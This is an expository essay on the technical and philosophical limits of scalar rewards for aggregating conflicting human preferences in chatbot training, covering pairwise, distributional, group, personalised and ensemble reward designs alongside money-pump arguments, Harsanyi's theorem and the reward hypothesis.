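A pairwise model predicts the preference of a randomly chosen person, so it still averages over people. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to every other answer and 49% put it last. A is a Condorcet winner, so the unregularised Nash policy always outputs A, and the minority always gets the answer it likes least. The policy would do the same if every annotator chose A over each alternative 51% of the time because the answers were almost equally good.

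A KL penalty makes this result less extreme but doesn't distinguish the two populations. If the original model writes both answers equally often, a penalty weight of 0.1 leads the trained model to write A 52% of the time. That share rises to 73% at a weight of 0.01 and above 99.9% at 0.001. These shares depend on the penalty the developer chose and on the 51% figure.

Mixing answers is also a poor way to protect minorities, because a group's share of the answers doesn't depend on its size in any simple way. In Condorcet's example, each of the three camps gets its first choice a third of the time and its last choice just as often. The policy mixes answers only when no answer wins every comparison. If there is such a winner, the policy always gives that answer, and a 49% minority that prefers a different one never gets it.

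Letting users choose from several answers helps only if the answers differ. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies policies that write k answers so that each user can pick a favourite. Some policies can achieve a win rate of k/(k+1), which rises towards 100% as k grows. The paper proves that repeated sampling from a Nash policy cannot guarantee this rate. If 51% of users prefer A, ten samples from the unregularised Nash policy would be ten copies of A.

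A pairwise model that captures a cycle perfectly still doesn't show what caused it. The two-to-one cycle could come from Condorcet's three camps, each with a clear favourite, or from a population in which everyone has the same cyclic preferences and follows them two-thirds of the time. The pairwise probabilities are identical, so the Nash policy chooses among the three answers with equal probability in both cases. With three camps, however, a chatbot that knew which camp a user belonged to could always write that person's favourite answer, which is impossible in the other population because nobody has a favourite.

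## Keeping several reward functions

A chatbot can give each user their favourite answer only if it has a record of who wants what. Neither a single score per answer nor pooled pairwise preferences contain this record. Developers can preserve more of the disagreement between users by storing several scores for each answer.

Suppose a user asks whether her short story is ready to publish. A blunt answer tells her that the plot doesn't work, and a gentle one praises her dialogue before suggesting a new ending. Sixty percent of annotators firmly prefer the blunt answer and 40% firmly prefer the gentle one. As in the earlier 60/40 example, a chatbot trained on a single score with a weak KL penalty would almost always be blunt. Researchers have proposed four designs that store more information than a single score.

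| Design | Training data | What the developer stores | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | Anonymous comparisons, sometimes with ratings | A distribution of scores for each answer | A rule that turns each distribution into a number |
| Group rewards | Comparisons with a code for each annotator | One reward function per group | A rule for weighing the groups |
| User rewards | Comparisons from each user | A reward function that depends on the user | The user's own reward function |
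| Calibrated ensemble | The share of votes for each answer in a pair | Several reward functions with weights | The way the developer or user picks among them |

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning trains a model on the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary reward model, but gives each answer a distribution of scores. One version stores the average and standard deviation of a normal curve, and the other stores a probability for each score on a fixed list. To predict a choice, both versions draw a random score for each answer from its distribution and pick the answer with the higher score.

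Suppose the 60% value the blunt answer at 1 and the gentle one at 0, and the other 40% do the reverse. The blunt answer's score is then 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, and the gentle answer's probabilities are reversed. If the model draws the two scores independently, the blunt answer wins 36% of the draws, the gentle one wins 16%, and 48% are ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the blunt answer 60%, which matches the votes, but the ties don't correspond to any real indifference, since everyone in this population prefers one answer. The two distributions show that people disagree about each answer, but not that the people who like one dislike the other.

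With independent draws, the version with a list of scores can also fit some majority cycles. Suppose A scores 2, 4 or 9, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five out of nine draws. This version can't fit the two-to-one cycle, because three independent scores can't produce a cycle whose majorities all exceed about 62%. The normal-curve version can't fit any majority cycle, because the answer with the higher average always wins more than half the draws.

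The spread can warn a developer that something is missing from the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues measure this with

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within answers)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the normal-curve version had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for both together. The other version's figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² for the combined labels shows that both models detected the conflict, although neither was given the standard each annotator had applied. The r² values themselves are harder to interpret because the two versions produced quite different ones for the same labels.

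Training a chatbot still requires one number per answer, so the developer has to choose a rule for getting it from the distribution. In the earlier jailbreak test, when the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range, harmful answers won 13% of the time, compared with 25% under the ordinary model. The improvement came entirely from this pessimistic rule, since ranking by the average of the same distributions let harmful answers win 32% of the time.

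Suppose the story example also includes a tactful answer that explains the plot problem, and everyone values it at 0.55. Ranking by averages puts the blunt answer first, with 0.6. Ranking by the bottom 1% puts the tactful answer first, because every other answer has some people who value it at 0.

Fang and colleagues set the scale of the spread with two labels, called anchors, which record whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Suppose 65% of judgments call the blunt answer at least acceptable and 55% call it excellent. Only 10% of judgments fall in between, so opinions must be far apart. With thresholds of 0 and 2, as before, the fitted normal curve has an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 7.7. A bland answer that 95% call at least acceptable and 5% call excellent has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.6.

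Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. Bradley-Terry scored 71.7%, a normal-curve model without anchors scored 73.2%, and three anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the anchors were ratings from other models, so the anchored models had information about quality that the other two lacked. Giving Bradley-Terry the same ratings would show how much of the gain comes from modelling the spread. Fang and colleagues also trained chatbots on these rewards but evaluated them with a single scalar reward model, which can't show whether users with opposing tastes were better off.

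### One reward function per group

Chakraborty and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each group of annotators without knowing the groups in advance. They use a form of expectation-maximisation that assigns each annotator to the group whose reward function best predicts all her choices, then refits each group's reward function to its members' choices. The algorithm repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The developer needs an identifier for each annotator and has to choose the number of groups.

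In the story example, using two groups gives one reward function that favours the blunt answer and one that favours the gentle answer. This preserves the disagreement between groups, but each function still averages out any disagreement within its own group. Three groups could also preserve Condorcet's cycle, because each group's ranking would have its own reward function.

The developer still wants one chatbot for everyone. MaxMin-RLHF trains it by repeatedly finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that reward. Suppose each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. If the chatbot is blunt half the time, both groups get 0.5, and any other mix leaves one group with less. If the tactful answer is available, the chatbot should always give it, since both groups then get 0.55.

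The sizes of the groups make no difference, so the chatbot would treat the two groups the same way even if 99% of users wanted bluntness. Defenders of the rule see this as protection for minorities, but it also lets a very small group determine what everyone else gets.

The rule also compares reward levels between groups, but the labels give no basis for that comparison. Adding 10 to every score in the blunt group's reward function leaves its predictions unchanged. But the gentle group would then always have the lower reward, so the chatbot would always be gentle. Someone has to decide what level of reward makes two groups equally well off, and that decision can affect the chatbot's behavior more than the annotators' choices do.

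In the film-review experiment, training on a single reward did not reflect the 20% of preferences that favoured short reviews, but MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

For a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different tastes. The algorithm sorted all 60 training users into the correct two groups by its fourth round. A single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times larger.

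The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model. These are the win rates by the second group's standards in three pairs of groups:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

MaxMin helped the second group without hurting the first, which did slightly better than under either single reward. The second group gained 2 to 8 points over the middle row, which is the fairest comparison because the expectation-maximisation step used groups of equal size. Each test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

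Results with groups of equal size may also overstate how well MaxMin works. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that MaxMin performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, the case it is meant to help. The paper proposes learning the traits that groups share from everyone's labels instead of fitting each group separately. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin.

### A reward function for each user

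Personalised methods make the user an input to the reward function. *FaST* (2025) does this with a weighted sum:

reward of an answer for user u = λ₁(u) × feature 1 + λ₂(u) × feature 2 + …

Each feature score comes from a fixed reward model that all users share. The method learns nothing about a user except her weights, which it fits to the answers she picked from lists of options. The formula for these choices extends Bradley-Terry from two options to several.

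Suppose the features are directness and warmth. The blunt answer scores 1 on directness and 0 on warmth, and the gentle answer scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 2 and 0 picks the blunt answer 88% of the time, and a user with weights of 0 and 2 picks the gentle one just as often. Keeping both reward functions preserves the disagreement, and each user's function determines which answer she gets.

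A few choices can be enough to separate two camps. Suppose every user picks her preferred style 80% of the time. A developer who knows nothing about a user should guess that she wants bluntness, and will be right 60% of the time. Guessing from her first choice between the two styles raises that to 80%, using the majority of her first three choices raises it to 90%, and using the majority of her first five raises it to 94%.

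Real users differ in many more ways, so researchers test how well their methods work with limited data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 100 or 150 training comparisons from each known user and 50 from each new one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a distribution for a new user from a small set of her choices, then uses it to derive her weights on shared reward functions. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters similar preferences to help with new users who have given little feedback. Clustering brings back some of the problems of groups, since a new user may not resemble the people the method compares her with.

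Personalised rewards can also average over one person's conflicting wishes. In *FaST*, a user's weights are the same for every prompt. If she wants blunt comments on her code and gentle ones on her poetry, the fitted weights will be a compromise unless the features distinguish the two situations. The method also gives each answer a single score per user, so it cannot represent cycles in her preferences or pairs of answers she finds incomparable.

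### An ensemble that reproduces the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep several reward functions without needing to know who the annotators are. The training data record the share of annotators who preferred each answer in a pair. The developer stores reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each function casts a vote for the answer it scores higher:

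ensemble's share for A over B = total weight of the functions with r(A) > r(B)

The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this share equals the annotators' share on every pair. Two functions are enough for the story, one that favours the blunt answer with weight 0.6 and another that favours the gentle answer with weight 0.4.

An ensemble can also fit the two-to-one cycle exactly, by giving each of Condorcet's three rankings a weight of one third. It can't fit a cycle within one person's preferences, because each reward function puts the answers in a consistent order. If every annotator preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the best an ensemble could do on all three pairs at once is to predict each preference with probability two-thirds.

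Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of k reward functions can always achieve an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). They do this by picking k annotators at random and weighting their reward functions equally, much like an opinion poll. A poll of 25 people has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, so 25 functions can achieve an average squared error of at most 0.01, however large the population is. But the developer doesn't have the annotators' reward functions, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general.

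The researchers build the ensemble one function at a time. They train a reward model on the vote shares, calculate what the ensemble still gets wrong, train the next model on those errors and readjust all the weights. They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower errors on new prompts than the best possible single reward function, and the improvement levelled off at about six functions.

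This comparison overstates the benefit of an ensemble because it treats a single reward function as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer. On a 60/40 pair, that prediction has a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model could predict 60% and have no error. An ensemble's real advantage is that a developer can train a different policy on each function.

The choice then comes when someone uses the chatbot. Halpern and colleagues describe three options:

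- The chatbot shows the user answers from all the policies, or combines them into one consensus answer.
- It picks the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated.
- It picks a policy at random according to the weights, so that it is blunt 60% of the time.

Choosing at random gives only 52% of users the style they want, as the earlier 60/40 example showed. Asking the user would do better, but only if the stored functions match real people, which vote shares can't guarantee. Suppose 60% of annotators want a blunt answer about the story and 60% want one about a business plan. These could be the same people, or as few as 20% of annotators could want bluntness both times. An ensemble with one consistently blunt function and one consistently gentle function would fit the vote shares in either case.

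Pairwise calibration also does not show which of several answers people like best. In the earlier example of short, medium and long answers, every pair could split evenly whether or not people shared the same favourites. Halpern and colleagues note that finding out would require rankings or choices from larger sets.

### Why fixed weights bring the problem back

Many developers score answers separately for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. If they then add up the scores with fixed weights, they get

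total = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + …

A weighted sum of reward functions is itself a scalar reward function, so it has the same limits. With weights of 0.6 for directness and 0.4 for warmth, the blunt answer gets 0.6 and the gentle answer gets 0.4 for every user. Averaging the functions in a calibrated ensemble would have the same effect.

Adding scores also assumes that enough of one quality can make up for any lack of another. Suppose the tactful answer scores 0.45 on both directness and warmth. Its total is 0.45 for any weights that add up to 1, while either the blunt or the gentle answer always gets at least 0.5. No weights can put the tactful answer first, although a user who wants some directness and some warmth in every answer might prefer it. Under the same assumption, a sufficiently helpful answer can outscore a refusal no matter how harmful the answer is, unless the developer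 limits the scores.

*FaST* also uses a weighted sum, but its weights differ between users, which preserves their disagreement. Keeping the scores separate until the developer knows the user or the situation similarly preserves disagreement, but it requires labels that record which quality the annotator was judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this information is often missing, for instance when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

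### What the extra information costs

All these designs, except the basic version of distributional preference learning, need more data than a majority label for each pair. A calibrated ensemble needs several votes on the same pair, but a few votes give only a rough estimate of the split. With four annotators and a true 60/40 split, the observed split has an average squared error of 0.06 from sampling alone, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have that error.

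Personalised reward models raise privacy problems. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that they generally rely on persistent user identifiers or logs of past interactions. To test some of them, the researchers had a language model summarise each user's history as a short description of her preferences, interests and style. Such a description may reveal more than the user intended. For example, a student who keeps choosing answers about the Pell Grant probably has a low income. Calibrated ensembles avoid collecting this information during training, but a user still has to disclose something about herself for the chatbot to pick the right policy.

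Grouping people reduces the data needed about each person, but someone has to define the groups. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very small groups may not provide enough data for training. In MaxMin-RLHF, the choice of groups also affects how much influence people have over the policy, because every group the developer recognises counts equally.

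Keeping several reward functions is a serious problem when people want things that harm others. Suppose some users want help writing abusive messages. A personalised reward function would learn to score crueller messages higher for them. If MaxMin-RLHF put these users in a group of their own, they would be the worst-off group whenever the chatbot refused to help, and training would push the chatbot towards helping them.

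Halpern and colleagues try to limit such cases by removing reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, and they prove that this can be done with little loss of calibration. But the method can also remove harmless views, because it tests only how unusual a view is. Suppose 5% of annotators disagree with the other 95% on every pair. The minority's function disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 95% of the time, and the majority's 5% of the time. A rule that removes functions with more than ten times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's function, whether those people prefer abusive responses or just simpler language. Removing it would raise the average squared error only from 0 to 0.0025.

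To tell these cases apart, the developer has to judge the preferences themselves as well as count how many people hold them. Halpern and colleagues accept that reproducing the population's split isn't always appropriate, and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. They prefer small ensembles to full personalisation partly because they worry about echo chambers, in which a chatbot keeps confirming what each user already believes.

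### When one person's answer affects another

Personalisation avoids conflict only when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Feedback on a short story comes close, since one writer loses nothing when another gets gentler comments. But many requests affect other people. If a manager asks for help telling an employee that his work is poor, she may want a blunt message while he would much prefer a gentle one. Even with a perfect reward function for each of them, the chatbot can write only one message.

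A developer could include the employee's preferences in the manager's reward function, but would then have to decide how much weight to give them, which brings back the problem of combining preferences. The employee may also never have used the chatbot, in which case there are no labels from him.

The same is true of the question about physically disciplining a pet. A personalised chatbot would refuse some owners and give others a list of methods. Every owner would get the answer she prefers, but the animals would bear the consequences.

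## Whether choosing requires a single number anyway

When the manager asks for a message to her employee, the chatbot has to write something. A defender of scalar rewards can therefore accept that people's preferences conflict and still argue that someone must turn them into a single ranking before a system can act. On this view, a reward function is meant to determine what the system does, so it doesn't need to record preferences accurately.

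A single choice doesn't require a full ranking. The chatbot can pick the blunt message without ranking the gentle and tactful ones against each other. A Nash policy also chooses between answers in a cycle without scoring them. We can always describe a choice afterwards by giving the chosen message a score of 1 and the others 0, but those scores come from the choice and could not have guided it. The defence is stronger when a system makes a series of choices, because choices that each look reasonable can add up to a loss.

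### Paying to go round in a circle

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of rational choice, begins with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs him only a little pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. He holds contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap:

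1. He pays $20 to swap A for C.
2. He pays $20 to swap C for B.
3. He pays $20 to swap B for A.

He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can start again. This is a money pump. It wouldn't work on someone who scored every combination of contract and money and accepted only swaps that raised the score, because ending up with the same contract and less money would lower it.

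The professor can escape this version by thinking ahead. Suppose he knows that the dean will make these three offers and stop as soon as he refuses one. If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, so accepting the second means ending up with A again, $60 poorer. He would rather keep C, so he refuses the second offer. He has then paid $20 for a contract he prefers to the original.

The dean can get around this by changing the offers. First, the professor can pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B for free. If he refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C, also for free. The professor again works backwards. He would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so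 he pays, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

*Money-Pump Arguments* claims that preferences are irrational if, in even one possible situation, they would force someone to pay for what he could have kept for free, whether or not such situations are common. A developer has a more practical concern, because an AI system that buys things for a group and follows the majority at every step could pay for a series of swaps that leads back to where it started, even if everyone in the group has consistent preferences.

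That is a good reason to stop the system's choices from going in a circle, but it gives the developer no reason to choose one ranking over another. There are six ways to rank three answers without ties, and a system that sticks to any of them is safe from the pump, even if the ranking puts everyone's least favourite answer first.

### Avoiding the loss without a complete ranking

The professor could also protect himself by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. He would keep A for free, but at the last offer he would have to turn down C, which he prefers to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that it is irrational to choose against your own preference, and that having decided to follow a plan is no reason to follow it. If he instead changes his preferences to fit the plan, that suggests something was wrong with the original ones.

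Remembering past choices works better for someone who can't compare two options. Suppose, as before, that someone prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B. If she starts with A+, she might swap it for B and then swap B for A, since she has no preference against either trade. She would end up with A when she could have kept A+. If she refuses anything worse than an option she has already given up, she will turn down A and keep B. Unlike the professor, she never has to act against a preference, because she has none between A and B.

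*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this idea into a formal rule and proves that agents that follow it never choose a plan that is worse, by their own preferences, than another available plan. The preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain cycles. Under further conditions, the result also holds when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

The article also examines agents who meet options they had not foreseen. It proves that some sets of options always remain unranked, however many choices the agent makes, so remembering past choices never completes the ranking.

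*Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless constructs a longer series of offers meant to force someone with incomplete preferences to pay. The argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. Once A+ is gone, losing it is a sunk cost, so swapping B for A would not be irrational. The person who remembers giving up A+ rejects this assumption. A developer can build such a memory into an AI system without settling whether rationality requires it.

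*There are no coherence theorems* argues more broadly that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or risk such losses, although people cite theorems for this claim. A critic could reply that the developer might as well build an agent with complete preferences, which would avoid the losses without a special rule. This is a fair point if the developer cares only about what the agent does, but that agent would not distinguish a preference from an arbitrary choice.

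*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates the difference with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. A score of 1 for hay and 0 for water would give the same prediction, but it would wrongly imply that the mule preferred hay all along.

### Scores that depend on more than the answer

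A defender of scalar rewards can also try to remove the contradictions by giving the reward function more information. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His reason for the last preference is that he would be a coward if he turned down the mountains. Staying at home is then really two outcomes, and four scores match all his choices:

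| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Staying at home instead of visiting Rome | 4 |
| Visiting Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Staying at home instead of mountaineering | 1 |

The same method can reproduce any cycle. Let r(A | B) be A's score when B is the alternative, and set it to half the log-odds of preferring A to B. Log-odds change sign when the answers are swapped, so

r(A | B) − r(B | A) = ½ℓ(A,B) − ½ℓ(B,A) = ℓ(A,B)

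In the two-to-one cycle, each answer scores 0.35 when paired with the answer it usually beats and −0.35 when paired with the one it usually loses to. These scores predict every comparison exactly.

However, this function needs both answers as input, so it is a pairwise preference model in another form. It also doesn't give a developer a way to reward a single answer from the policy. Averaging each answer's two scores gives zero for all three, the same tie that Bradley-Terry training produces.

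Adding the person or the context to the reward function's input is often more natural. If the input includes which laptop a user has, or which of Condorcet's three camps she belongs to, the function can give her preferred answer the highest score. Dong and colleagues showed that adding more detail about the answers themselves would not remove the cycle.

This defence works, but only because the same answer now has several scores. It therefore concedes that one number per answer was not enough.

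It also needs a limit on what counts as a relevant difference. If any detail could make two outcomes different, we could call any series of choices consistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The type of laptop counts under this rule, since a user can reasonably care whether the instructions fit hers, but the side of the screen an answer appeared on presumably doesn't.

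### Adding up different people's interests

Knowing everything about the manager and the employee would still not settle which message to send. The economist John Harsanyi offered a powerful argument for using a single number in such cases. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed that a society meeting certain conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the conditions as follows:

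- What is better for each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
- What is better for society satisfies the same four conditions.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

A prospect here is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people sharing fruit, and the same steps work for the manager and her employee.

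Suppose each person's utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let V(m, e) be society's value for an outcome worth m to the manager and e to the employee, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(1, 1) = 1.

Now compare two coin tosses. The first gives (m, e) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (m, 0) on heads and (0, e) on tails. The manager has an even chance of m or 0 in both, and the employee has an even chance of e or 0 in both. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so they must be equally good for society. Society values a toss at the average of its outcomes, so

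V(m, e) = V(m, 0) + V(0, e)

For the manager, an outcome worth m is as good as a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability m and the worst otherwise. If the employee gets his worst outcome either way, society must agree with her, so V(m, 0) = m · V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the employee. Writing w for V(1, 0) and v for V(0, 1) gives

V(m, e) = w · m + v · e

The two weights add up to 1 because V(1, 1) = 1.

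The theorem guarantees that the weights exist but doesn't determine their values. The weight w is the value society places on giving the manager her best outcome and the employee his worst, which is what they disagree about. Suppose the blunt message is worth 1 to her and 0 to him, the gentle one is worth 0 to her and 1 to him, and the tactful one is worth 0.55 to both. The blunt message is best if w is above 0.55, the gentle one if w is below 0.45, and the tactful one if w is in between.

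A developer can't learn from comparison labels which of these is right. The manager prefers the blunt message to the tactful one and the tactful one to the gentle one. The employee ranks them in the opposite order, and each would make the same choices whatever w was. Asking them to choose between gambles would reveal more about each person's preferences, but the zero and unit of each utility scale would still be arbitrary. If the employee's scale ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, his weight would have to be a tenth as large to give the same result. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can choose scales that make the weights disappear from the formula. But then the choice of scales determines how much each person counts.

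Harsanyi held that the weights can have an objective basis if we know enough about the individuals, and otherwise depend on value judgments. A developer with anonymous labels knows very little about the people who gave them. Standard training ranks answers by average win rate, so it doesn't even produce a weighted sum.

The theorem's assumptions can also be disputed. One is that society can rank every pair of prospects, so anyone who believes that some conflicts have no ranking can reject the theorem. Another is independence, which the economist Peter Diamond objected to in 1967. Suppose the blunt and gentle messages are the only options, and society finds them equally good. Under a weighted sum, tossing a coin between them is then no better than sending the blunt one. Many people would think the toss fairer because it gives the employee a chance of getting the gentle one.

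### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward received over time. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving reward maximisation. They recognised that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

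Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents should receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. They point out that a weighted sum can miss good compromises, as in the earlier example where no weights could put the tactful answer first. This objection applies to weighted sums but not to all scalar rewards. For example, a reward equal to the lower of an answer's directness and warmth scores is a single number, and it would put the tactful answer first.

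Having several objectives doesn't rule out a scalar. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains, a shopper who cares about both apples and oranges may still be able to compare every bundle of fruit, in which case one utility function can represent her preferences.

Vamplew and colleagues also give the example of absolute priorities, where one objective always comes first and the next only breaks ties. Suppose a driverless taxi should never accept extra risk of a crash to arrive on time. If the reward is 1 for arriving on time, 0.9 for arriving late and −1,000 for crashing, the taxi will accept an extra crash risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 to be on time. A larger penalty lowers this limit but never brings it to zero. However, few people want such an absolute rule, since every taxi journey carries some risk.

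*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals a reward function can express. It defines a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a reward function can express them, provided that the reward can depend on the whole history so far. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the history's utility. But an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute this reward.

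A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. The utility of a history h with t added at the start is then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions.

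A goal that penalises risk can violate the fifth condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximise the average total minus three times the variance. If it chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, the total is always 1 and the variance is zero, so it scores 1. If it always chooses 1, the average total is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so it scores only 0.75. But a reward that depends only on the latest step can't favour choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. The remedy is again to add information to the reward function's input, in this case the first number received.

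Preferences under a fixed budget can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to save passengers as much time as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A saves 5 minutes and uses 10 units, and route B saves 8 minutes and uses 12. The company prefers A because B is over budget. Now mix each route equally with route C, which saves no time and uses 4 units. Mixing A with C saves 2.5 minutes and uses 7 units on average, while mixing B with C saves 4 minutes and uses 8. Both mixtures are within budget, so the company now prefers the one with B.

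The theorem does not show that human preferences meet its conditions. Bowling and colleagues treat transitivity as a requirement for any coherent goal, and respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour. This may be reasonable for an engineer designing a taxi, who can decide what the goal should be. It is less helpful to a developer trying to learn what many people want, because majority preferences can be intransitive even when nobody has behaved irrationally.

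*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that make all options comparable. It recommends that researchers keep this restriction in mind and consider other ways of describing goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that much of the history of rewards has far less to do with the range of goals they can express than with their usefulness for computation. This usefulness is probably the best practical reason to use a scalar during training, but it doesn't require the developer to keep only the scalar.

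### When a decision has to be reopened

Suppose the manager's company decides that its chatbot should weight managers' interests at 0.6 and employees' at 0.4. The three messages then score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, so the chatbot sends the blunt one. It needs only these totals to carry out the company's decision.

A year later, after complaints from staff, the company decides to weight both sides equally. If it has kept only the totals, it can't tell whether the chatbot should change, because very different situations could have produced them:

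| Message | Stored total | If the two sides conflict (manager, employee) | If they agree (manager, employee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.60 | 1, 0 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Tactful | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Gentle | 0.40 | 0, 1 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If the two sides conflict, weighting them equally gives the blunt and gentle messages totals of 0.50 each and the tactful one 0.55, so the chatbot should switch to the tactful message. If they agree, the totals stay the same and the chatbot should keep sending the blunt one. The stored totals record the decision to be blunt, but not whether it overrode the employee's interests.

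If the company had stored two scores for each message, it could have recalculated the totals immediately. Vamplew and colleagues' second argument for vector rewards makes this point, and it is stronger than their objection to weighted sums. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the objectives' importance changes, while an agent trained only on a scalar reward has no basis for doing so.

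A developer can also record which trade-offs remain undecided. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), a designer answers a series of questions about which outcomes are better. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the result is the whole range that remains. If the company's managers and staff had agreed only that the tactful message was better than the gentle one, the manager's weight could be anything above 0.45. Choosing 0.6 would make the chatbot blunt, but the stored range would show that they had never agreed to this.

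Going back to the original labels would help only if they recorded whether a manager or an employee had made each choice. If the company had pooled them anonymously, it would have to ask both sides again.
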